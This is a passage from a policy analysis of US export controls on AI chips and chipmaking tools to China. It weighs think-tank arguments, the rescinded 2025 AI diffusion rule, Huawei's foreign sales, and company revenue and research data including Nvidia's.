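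In December 2025 Miller named four risks to the lead: software advances could make compute less important, Chinese factories could do better than expected, smuggling could increase, and other countries could start using Chinese chips. He saw no evidence that smuggling was large enough to affect the strategic balance, and thought it could not supply vast data centres.

A year later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. Huawei shipped about 800,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2025, according to FDD Action. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about diverted chips on 3 December 2026, but the hearing left important questions open (McGuire, 2026,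 *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). If the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is right, Miller was too confident that large-scale smuggling was implausible, and China has much more compute than its own production suggests.

The legal sales that Miller warned against could also be very large. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) later estimated that the January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips could give China compute equal to nearly 900,000 H200s. That is more than Huawei's 2025 shipments of the 910C, a less powerful chip. Sales on that scale would narrow the lead considerably but not close it, since Nvidia shipped about 5 million of its faster Blackwell chips in 2025.

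### Fedasiuk on lithography and negotiations

Fedasiuk divides the competition into four races: building the best models, adopting AI at home, spreading it abroad, and recovering from shocks. In the April briefing, he put the United States clearly ahead in building models and saw lasting American strengths in recovering from shocks. He was less sure who led in adoption, and thought China could quickly catch up in spreading AI abroad. All four depend on compute, which he and Singleton treat as a strategic asset rather than an ordinary commercial product.

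Fedasiuk thinks Congress can do little directly to slow China's progress in HBM or packaging. This may be too pessimistic about HBM, since the memory maker ChangXin could still buy American tools in September 2025.

He would concentrate on the DUV machines that print logic dies. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of them from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024. Each costs roughly $100 million and needs constant servicing by engineers from the manufacturer, ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would ban servicing the machines already in China and tighten the rules on selling new ones. According to FDD Action, the bill could put Huawei's machines out of use within a few years if enforced. It had not become law as of early December 2026.

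Fedasiuk and Singleton gave their briefing shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. They warned against bargaining with the controls, which Singleton said risked turning "a long-term strategic advantage into a short-term diplomatic giveaway". Fedasiuk wants Congress to write the controls into law to set "the floor of America's negotiating position". A president could then no longer offer to lift them at a summit.

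Washington had already made one such trade in July 2025, when it dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software in exchange for rare-earth magnets. Deals like this may teach Beijing that it can get controls lifted by withholding something America needs, which supports Fedasiuk's warning. But the United States got the magnets, and it could not have offered that trade if the licence requirement had been written into law. Writing a control into law would also make it harder to relax once Chinese companies could make the product themselves, which is when ITIF wants the government to relax it.

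### Scissors on investment and Beijing's aims

Scissors's case for restricting technology also covers American investment in Chinese technology. In May 2024 he testified at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) that American policy was contradictory. Export controls limited what China could buy from American companies, and a government committee limited which American companies it could acquire, yet American investors could freely finance the development of the same technologies in China. The government was subsidising chip factories at home while Americans invested in competing factories in China and in state-backed Chinese chip companies.

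Most of the debate concerned direct investment, in which a company builds a new business or takes a notable stake in an existing one. Scissors was more worried about portfolio investment, the purchase of shares and bonds. American holdings of Chinese and Hong Kong securities rose from $516 billion in 2016 to $1.4 trillion in 2020, then fell to $910 billion in 2022. Direct investment was only $215 billion that year.

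The Treasury published no breakdown of the portfolio money by industry, so no one could tell how much of it supported chipmaking. Scissors could not show that it had made much difference to Chinese chip companies. Buying existing shares from another investor also gives a company no new money directly, and he accepted that a dollar of portfolio investment matters less than a dollar of direct investment. His first recommendation was that Congress require the Treasury to publish a breakdown by industry.

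He also wanted Congress to ban American investment in three to six critical sectors. If Congress could not agree on the sectors, he wanted the ban to cover every activity for which the government had refused an export licence in the previous five years. He preferred bans on whole technologies to lists of companies, and thought the Entity List made little sense for China, because the Chinese state can move assets from a listed company to an unlisted one and private companies cannot refuse to cooperate with the state. He wanted criminal penalties for deliberate evasion, and said that without painful enforcement the government should stop pretending to take the issue seriously.

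In 2024, Scissors predicted that Beijing would replace foreign chip companies whatever Washington did. He thought new American investment in chipmaking in China could fall to zero by 2027, as growing Chinese output created a glut. China would then welcome American companies only if they handed over advanced technology or produced solely for export to the United States.

In November 2026 Scissors applied the same view of Beijing to Nvidia. Huang and others had argued that China would stay dependent on American technology if American companies kept selling it chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* describes this as a plan to "addict" China, on the reasoning that sales would make American products the Chinese standard, whereas staying out would push Chinese companies to develop alternatives. In *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants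 Their Own Lab*, Scissors (2026) answered that Huang and the others "utterly fail to grasp" Xi Jinping's intention to make China less dependent on the world and ignore Xi's successes so far.

His answer undermines the argument that selling to China keeps it dependent. It also complicates the case for denial, because the more China has succeeded in replacing foreign technology, the less time the United States gains by withholding it. American Compass argues that China already wants to close the gap, so selling it chips or chipmaking tools increases only its ability to do so.

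In 2024, Scissors wanted Congress to act because a new president could cancel or ignore an executive order. He returned to the point twice in November 2026. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China* (Scissors, 2026), he urged Republicans to pass serious legislation before the new Congress took over and called the alternative "near-total failure". Two weeks later, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race.

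### Differences among the three scholars

Miller saw little evidence in late 2025 that Chinese chip production was close to catching up. Four months later, FDD Action warned in its summary that Huawei's inefficient process could still produce the millions of logic dies that China needs to challenge American dominance from 2027. Both could be true if an HBM shortage keeps Chinese companies from turning their dies into finished chips. But in that case, a ban on servicing DUV machines would achieve little until China had enough HBM.

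The three scholars also favour different policies. Scissors would restrict entire technologies and cut off investment in them. Fedasiuk would target lithography machines and write the controls into law. Miller's testimony gives much more attention to researchers and electricity, and he sees a benefit in selling advanced chips under security controls to partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because they would then have less reason to build their AI systems on Chinese chips.

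### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

ITIF's objection that controls help Chinese chipmakers has supporters outside the industry. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so building the rival it fears. Analysts quoted in November 2026 by Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*, expected tighter controls to hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term but possibly to speed up Chinese chip development.

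Fedasiuk and Singleton reply that Xi's campaign for self-reliance began before nearly all the American controls. Miller's estimate that Chinese governments have spent heavily on chips since 2014 supports them. So does Mueller's own evidence that Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips and set up a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, the Chinese government also held back imports of H200s in 2026 after Washington had licensed them, to steer buyers towards domestic chips.

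This evidence shows that the controls did not start the campaign, but they could still have sped it up, because a government may want domestic chips long before its companies do. Huawei had TSMC make its Ascend chips until American restrictions stopped it, and a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little commercial reason to accept worse ones. Beijing can order companies to buy Chinese chips, but American controls can lead even companies that would have resisted such an order to buy them.

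Fedasiuk and Singleton argue that controls raise China's costs, delay its progress and force it to use weaker substitutes. They do not claim that controls will stop China from making its own chips. Singleton asked Congress to judge controls by whether they create "strategic friction" for Beijing and give the United States time. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls can delay China but thinks they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

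The length of the delay the United States gains probably depends on whether it restricts chips and tools together. In 2023 and 2024 it tightened its chip controls while Chinese factories were still importing hundreds of DUV machines. ITIF's fear was reasonable under those conditions. Fedasiuk concludes from the same experience that the United States should restrict the tools more tightly, and ITIF also supports controls on tools that China cannot soon copy.

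### Whether allies will cooperate

Tool controls work only if other countries join in, and Dutch and Japanese cooperation began only in 2022, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for pressing allies to match American controls and not sell China what American companies could not. David Feith of the Hudson Institute pointed out that the government had not achieved this by June 2026.

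Fedasiuk and Singleton accept that when allied companies fill the gap, American companies bear the cost and China still gets some of the technology. The MATCH Act would force allied companies to comply by applying American export law to foreign DUV machines that contain parts made with American technology. ASML and the Dutch government would then have to choose between obeying and risking a conflict with Washington. This could work while ASML has no substitute for the American parts, but it also gives foreign toolmakers a reason to look for one.

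Mueller objects that the United States cannot exploit its hold over compute without extending controls to more and more of the digital economy. There is some evidence for this. Controls now cover remote access to chips in foreign data centres as well as the chips themselves, and in 2026 Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Fedasiuk and Singleton want to go further and have Congress act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, because it lets Chinese companies gain some of the benefit of American compute without buying chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment on Wired-Gov, also argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

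### What denial costs

The New York Fed concluded in April 2024 that export controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" that make the technologies the government wants to protect. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites this study and predicts that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking tools. That prediction is a problem for the AEI scholars because their strongest proposals concern these tools.

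Scissors told the commission that the cost of restricting investment would be trivial. As an extreme case, he supposed that the government had barred half of the increase in portfolio investment from 2017 to 2020 and that investors had earned 3 percentage points less on that money. He put the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year, but half of the increase was about $440 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $13 billion a year. His figure is right only for the money added in one average year. Investors might still have lost nothing, or even gained, because Shanghai's main share index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while the American S&P 500 had more than quadrupled. These estimates don't include what chipmakers or toolmakers lose when they cannot sell to China.

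Fedasiuk answers ITIF's argument about research revenue more directly. He and Singleton said that American companies and allied customers could not buy enough chips or memory in 2026, so supply, not demand, limited chipmakers' revenue. If Nvidia sells a chip to China in such a market, another customer goes without and Nvidia earns about the same. ITIF's model instead assumes that no one else buys the chips China would have bought. Fedasiuk also called it "a fool's errand" to sell Chinese labs the compute to train models that compete with American ones around the world.

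His answer is weaker for the H200 if Nvidia can make this older chip without using scarce parts or factory capacity that it needs for Blackwell. Sales to China would then add revenue without taking chips from American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines whether such sales would take chips from other buyers, and estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The shortage may also end. Once chipmakers can meet all the demand from other countries, Chinese orders would again add to the money available for research, and the AEI scholars would have to argue that the lead in compute is worth losing that money.

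## The 2025 AI diffusion rule: objections to a policy that was never applied

ITIF and the AEI scholars argue mainly about sales to China, but the AI diffusion rule concerned sales to the rest of the world. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have capped the computing power most countries could buy from American chipmakers. ITIF predicted that the caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months after its release, before any exporter had to comply with it.

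### Why BIS wrote the rule

In 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to several countries other than China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centres, or building data centres abroad under shell companies, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The requirement also gave Washington bargaining power. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati technology company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. But the negotiations took months, and officials did not want to repeat them for every country and deal.

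The diffusion rule offered standard terms instead. BIS also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. A senior White House official told reporters that American models were only 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts" (Defense One, 2025).

### Three groups of countries

The rule would have let 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, buy American chips almost without restriction. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have stayed under the existing bans. About 150 countries were in a middle group, including India, Israel, Mexico, Singapore and 19 of NATO's 32 members.

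Buyers in the middle group had four ways to obtain advanced chips. The limits below, converted into H100s, come from The White House (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer | About 1,700 chips a year, with no licence |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer | A national cap of about 50,000 chips through 2027, shared by all such buyers |
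| National validated end user | An approved company from any country not under embargo | About 320,000 chips per company in each country through 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from the United States or an allied country | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25 percent in all of them |

Only chips sold under an ordinary licence counted towards the national cap. A government could double the cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the US government on export controls, energy and technology security. Companies that wanted approved status had to protect their data centres against theft and hacking. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation explained in a panel discussion, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that they also had to account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections. American companies with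 universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The controls covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations. No existing model met that threshold in January 2025. Developers could still publish the weights of open models, and the threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved.

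### How a country would have reached its cap

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, the measure it uses for individual chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the national cap as 790 million. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the cap equals about 50,000 H100s.

Suppose a university in a middle-group country orders 1,000 H100s. The order comes to 15.8 million, below the small-order exception's limit of 26.9 million, so the university needs no licence and the order doesn't count against the cap. A data-centre company without approved status then gets a licence for 30,000 H100s, which uses 474 million of the cap and leaves 316 million, enough for 20,000 more. If the national telephone company then orders 25,000, its order exceeds the cap by 5,000.

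The telephone company can apply for approved status, which would give it its own allocation. Its government can sign the agreement with Washington, which would leave room for 70,000 H100s instead of 20,000. The company can also rent computing power from a company with universal status, such as Microsoft. Or it can buy Nvidia's H20, which the rule did not cap, or buy from Huawei.

The cap allowed large projects by the standards of the time. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, pointed out on the ChinaTalk panel that the fastest American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons had 44,000 AI chips. But the limit would have tightened as chips improved and demand grew. A country could have imported only 25,000 of a new chip twice as powerful as an H100. BIS had not said what it would allow after 2027.

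### ITIF's forecast

Castro, then ITIF's vice president, said in a statement that the rule pressed other countries to choose between the United States and China. He thought many might choose "the side offering them uninterrupted access" to AI technology, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. In that case, he argued, the rule would alienate partners, strengthen China's position abroad and move revenue from American research to Chinese companies.

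A week earlier, ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) had predicted more firmly that, if forced to pick a side, "many will pick China". ITIF considered Chinese chipmakers such as Biren increasingly competitive and argued that customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That is true of many AI tasks, but the forecast then depends on how many chips Chinese suppliers can export, because replacing an American order takes more of the weaker chips.

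Good evidence supported the part of the forecast about alienating partners. The draft ITIF criticised exempted 20 countries, but BIS dropped Poland and Switzerland from the final list. The Council on Foreign Relations said many middle-group governments, particularly in the Gulf, "were furious". But an angry government may still buy American chips if they are the best it can get.

ITIF also doubted that officials could run the system. It asked how the government would choose between three American companies that each applied to ship 10,000 chips to a country with a cap of 25,000. BIS gave part of the answer in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, where it promised to publish how much of each country's allocation it had licensed, so companies could see how much was left. According to Heim, the first company to get a licence would use up part of the cap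 for everyone else. A late applicant could therefore lose a sale to a slower or more expensive rival that had applied earlier.

Castro also objected that the rule burdened American developers of closed models while foreign competitors could avoid it by using open ones. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open model answers much of this objection, because developers would have needed licences only for models that gave foreign users something no open model could.

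As an alternative, ITIF proposed controlling only the clusters used for the most advanced AI, which it estimated at 100,000 to 400,000 chips each. Few companies can build such clusters, and satellites can detect some of them. Most countries would then have faced no cap. But the proposal would not have stopped smugglers from buying chips in smaller lots, or Chinese companies from renting them in medium-sized data centres. Goodrich described reports of a data centre whose operator removed all its chips after Nvidia inspected it once.

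Others outside the industry shared ITIF's main concern. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) also predicted lower demand for American chips and more investment in foreign alternatives. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon. He instead expected middle-group countries to gradually begin working together on AI systems that were good enough for their needs and less dependent on Washington. This is more plausible than a rapid switch to China, but it would take many years to confirm.

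### The case for the rule

Defenders of the rule thought China had too few AI chips to take the customers the US might lose. The Carnegie Endowment reported that officials had discussed this risk at length over the previous year and concluded that China would not export many advanced chips while it could not meet its own demand. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips.

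Goodrich agreed, saying that China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced logic chips, was years behind in HBM, and was struggling to fill domestic orders from Baidu and Tencent. Foreign customers would also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips before they could use Huawei's. Heim had searched a database with hardware information for about 260 AI models and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. Goodrich expected buyers who wanted to avoid the licensing process to mostly choose the H20, in which case their money would still go to Nvidia.

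Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The rule required approved operators to give BIS a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. On this view, China's shortage of chips was a reason to impose conditions quickly, while buyers had no other supplier. Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with Chinese companies, argued that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries.

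This is a strong defence for 2025 and 2026, but it weakens as Chinese production grows. Heim thought the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that conditions in January 2025 would last. The Carnegie Endowment thought much of the concept was sound but warned that the rule was long, complex and full of compromises, and that it needed competent officials to prevent delays. A government that had to wait a year for a licence might look for another supplier even if its orders were well below the cap.

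### Miller and the Gulf states

Miller took part in the same ChinaTalk panel and mostly asked questions. He said the rule could be read as a major escalation or as a natural extension of controls that already divided countries into groups, but he did not choose between the two readings. When the host worried that the rule would hold back other countries' economies, Miller asked whether continued access to American models over the internet would solve this, since a country could use AI widely without owning many chips.

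In December 2025, Miller backed chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE under security controls, using the same reasoning Castro had used against the diffusion rule. Someone who wants to deny chips to China can therefore oppose tight limits on other buyers. But backing these sales did not mean rejecting the rule, which would have let an approved company such as G42 import up to 320,000 H100s under similar security conditions. Miller differs from ITIF mainly over sales to China.

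Miller also treats Chinese success abroad as evidence about export controls. In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* (2025), he named China's share of the AI infrastructure market as one of three tests of whether the controls had worked, along with its chipmaking and the quality of its models.

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that if chipmaking tools let Huawei make more chips, the United States would lose influence over AI projects in other countries, and a federal programme to promote American AI exports would suffer. This suggests that the United States could keep third countries on American technology without capping their purchases, because China would have few chips to offer them if it could not buy the tools. Goodrich had similarly said in January 2025 that the diffusion rule could not work unless the controls on chipmaking equipment did.

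### Rescission without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. FDD, which supports strict controls on China, criticised the rule in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) as too rigid for allies that wanted their own AI industries, but expected China to exploit the gaps left by its removal.

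The administration turned to deals with individual governments, beginning in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that this approach would involve dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, too many for the government's staff to handle. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported Senate Democrats' complaint that the Gulf deals would take scarce chips from American developers. Licences for the UAE carried a new condition that it invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home.

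In 2026 the Commerce Department considered extending that approach to other countries. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a draft based on the size of the order:

- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval.
- Larger orders would need permission from the department even to apply for a licence, and the buyer might have to accept inspections.
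- A company planning 200,000 or more in one country would have to promise investment in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances.

The draft also covered the 18 allies that the diffusion rule had left almost unrestricted, but the department denied that it was bringing back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The government withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*. A November 2026 rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule. It dealt with remote access by Chinese companies and set no new national caps.

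### Chinese AI chips in third countries

The caps never applied, so nobody can observe how buyers would have responded to them. Chinese sales abroad in 2025 and 2026 show only how well Chinese suppliers competed while most countries could still buy American chips without a national cap.

Huawei made little progress selling its AI chips abroad. In June 2026 it was still only considering offering its Ascend chips in Latin America, Patrick reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). By late August it had spent more than a year trying to sell them in the Gulf and Southeast Asia without a confirmed export for an AI data centre, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026).

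Huawei was then bidding to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 to train models and 600 to run them. Pixel Magazine estimated that together they would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. The State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with Egypt's president to expand cooperation on AI. Eight days later, Egypt announced a $1 billion AI data centre using Nvidia technology, as Nieuws.nl reported in *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026). The announcement did not settle what would happen to Huawei's bid.

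The diffusion rule would hardly have affected an order of this size. Even if 500 top Nvidia chips were each three times as powerful as an H100, they would equal 1,500 H100s, which a buyer could have imported under the small-order exception. Egypt's interest in Huawei is therefore weak evidence about the effects of caps. The American response is more informative because Washington competed for the customer by making a better offer, as ITIF had recommended in January 2025.

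Malaysia is a harder case for both sides. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). If it chose Huawei, it would be the first government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. But Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

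At about $30,000 per chip, the whole budget would buy some 16,500 H100s, a third of the national cap. The cap could still have blocked the project, because Malaysia had been adding data centres quickly and other buyers might have used up the country's allocation first. But Malaysia was considering Huawei when no cap was in force, so lifting the caps was not enough to keep it from looking beyond American suppliers. ITIF could reply that American policy remained unpredictable and that a government worried about being cut off had reason to want a second supplier. The reports do not show whether that worry, the price or something else made Huawei attractive.

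The near absence of exports counts against the stronger form of ITIF's forecast, at least for the first two years. If Huawei struggled to supply a few thousand chips abroad, it could not have replaced tens of thousands of H100s in each of many countries. But weak demand may explain some of the shortfall, since customers who could buy Nvidia chips had little reason to accept Huawei's, and BIS had warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips violated American controls. Caps would have increased demand for Chinese chips, and Huawei might have diverted some from Chinese customers to enter foreign markets.

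The slower drift that Harithas described remains possible. Huawei plans to release its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and wants to compete with Nvidia worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Huawei's cloud business began offering computing on its Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Counts of exported chips could miss this business because customers abroad can rent chips that never leave China.

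## What company accounts and research data show

ITIF expects export controls to cut American companies' revenue first and their research afterwards. Two studies have tested parts of this sequence using company data. One found that chip companies affected by the controls raised their research spending faster than others, while the other found that American suppliers lost sales, market value and customers. These findings may not conflict, because the studies cover different companies and years. Neither study tested whether losing Chinese sales led companies to cancel research.

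### Research spending at 30 chip companies

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip companies, at the end of September 2024. They come from the United States and allied countries. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, sorted the companies by what their managers told investors on earnings calls. One group had been affected by Huawei's addition to the Entity List in May 2019, and another by the October 2022 controls. Two companies were in both groups. The companies affected by neither measure served as the comparison group.

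Schumacher then added up each company's research spending and patent filings in the two years before and the two years after a measure. He took a simple average for each group so that the largest companies would not dominate the result.

| Increase over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | about 30% | about 30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | 21% | 12% |
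| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | 68% | 27% |

Patent offices publish applications only after 18 months, so he had no patent figures for the 2022 controls. He writes in the study's introduction that the companies affected in 2022 also had faster growth in patents, but the figures support this only for 2019. He found no manager who said that the Huawei listing had reduced innovation, but this is weak evidence because managers on these calls want investors to stay confident.

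CSIS found "no substantial evidence" so far of harm to the companies' ability to innovate. But the comparison works only if both groups would have grown equally fast without the controls, and after 2022 they almost certainly would not have. The government restricted chips for AI data centres and the tools for making them, and demand for those products then rose sharply. If the AI boom alone would have raised the affected companies' research by 90 percent and the controls had limited the increase to 68 percent, Schumacher's table would look the same.

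He himself suggests the AI boom as one explanation, along with government subsidies, the companies' intact ties to innovative customers and suppliers, and market shares and profits large enough to protect research from a loss of revenue. The 2019 comparison is fairer because it mostly predates the boom, but it concerns the loss of only one customer, though a very large one.

The study also chose companies by their place in the index in 2024, which may bias it toward finding no harm, since a company badly weakened by the controls could have dropped out by then. Still, the study makes ITIF's warning of a "death spiral" hard to defend, because that would require research at the leading companies to shrink, and it did not in the two years after the controls. The method could easily miss a smaller loss, in which research grew by less than it would have without the controls.

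### Suppliers whose customers went on a list

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the New York Fed study that Asia Society cites against the controls, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to American companies when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They collected the listings by hand and matched them with a commercial database of suppliers and customers.

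They first looked at share prices around 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. They estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market. In the 20 days after a listing, the shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than that estimate. This amounts to $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in all. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so the $130 billion is not comparable with the yearly sales losses in ITIF's model.

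Crosignani and colleagues used annual accounts from 2007 to 2022 to measure the effects on the suppliers' business. They compared affected suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before a listing to three years after it. Relative to those companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent them less and charged higher interest rates.

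The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with such customers than comparable companies did, and began 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships in China. The paper suggests that suppliers feared that more customers would be listed, or that unlisted customers would pass their products to listed ones.

New buyers did not make up for this, as the suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States or allied countries over the following three years. The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already supplied them earned more revenue after the listings. This supports ITIF's expectation that competitors take the lost sales, although the number of suppliers does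 not show whether the replacements were as good.

The study has a stronger comparison than CSIS's because it compares exporters to China with each other. It is less relevant to the dispute over AI chips because it covers suppliers in all industries and measures the effect of listing individual customers, whereas the controls since 2022 restrict sales of certain products to the whole country. The accounts also stop in 2022, before the AI boom. The main sample leaves out 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing of a customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Leaving them out probably makes the damage look somewhat larger, though the study reports similar, less precise results for the full sample.

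Most importantly, they did not measure research spending. They found no significant fall in capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) and inferred that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had not changed much. If companies treat research spending the same way, they would cut jobs but not research after losing sales, and both studies could be right. SIA's figures for the slump of 2001 and 2002 are consistent with this, since chipmakers largely protected their research budgets.

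### Nvidia's sales and research

No American company has more at stake in the AI chip controls than Nvidia, and its accounts cover the years missing from the New York Fed study. Its financial year ends in late January. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, and the latest figures are from its report for the quarter ending in July 2026.

| Period | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
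|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, even though the stricter rules of October 2023 were in force throughout. Nvidia was then selling the H20, which it had designed to comply with those rules. Revenue from China fell the next year, after the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchases it had already committed to, $1 billion less than it had first announced. The charge was larger than Nvidia's research budget of about $4 billion for that quarter.

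These figures count a sale as Chinese if the direct customer has its headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong, wherever the chips end up. Nvidia recorded $7.9 billion of Chinese revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but its shipments of H200s and related data-centre chips to China came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Graphics cards, workstation chips and other products outside data centres are unlikely to explain the rest, because they brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Some of the money probably came from Chinese-owned companies buying equipment for use or resale in other countries. China's 7 percent share therefore overstates what Nvidia still earned from AI chips inside China.

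Nvidia nevertheless reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier, according to its release of 17 November. That increase of $58.8 billion in quarterly revenue is not far below the $76.7 billion that Long estimated all American chipmakers earned in China in the whole of 2024. In August, Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China. Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that Nvidia made the same assumption in forecasting $130 billion for the following quarter.

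Nvidia's research spending also grew, though more slowly than its sales. It rose from $4.3 billion, or 9.2 percent of revenue, in the quarter to July 2025 to about $7.1 billion, or 7.4 percent, in the same quarter of 2026. Even if Nvidia cut research in proportion to lost sales, the cut would be less than half the size of the one Long's model assumes.

A proportional cut in research also looks unlikely. In that quarter, Nvidia paid its shareholders $25.7 billion through dividends and share buybacks, more than three times what it spent on research. It could lose a large part of its revenue and still pay for its research by returning less to shareholders.

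### Other designers and the toolmakers

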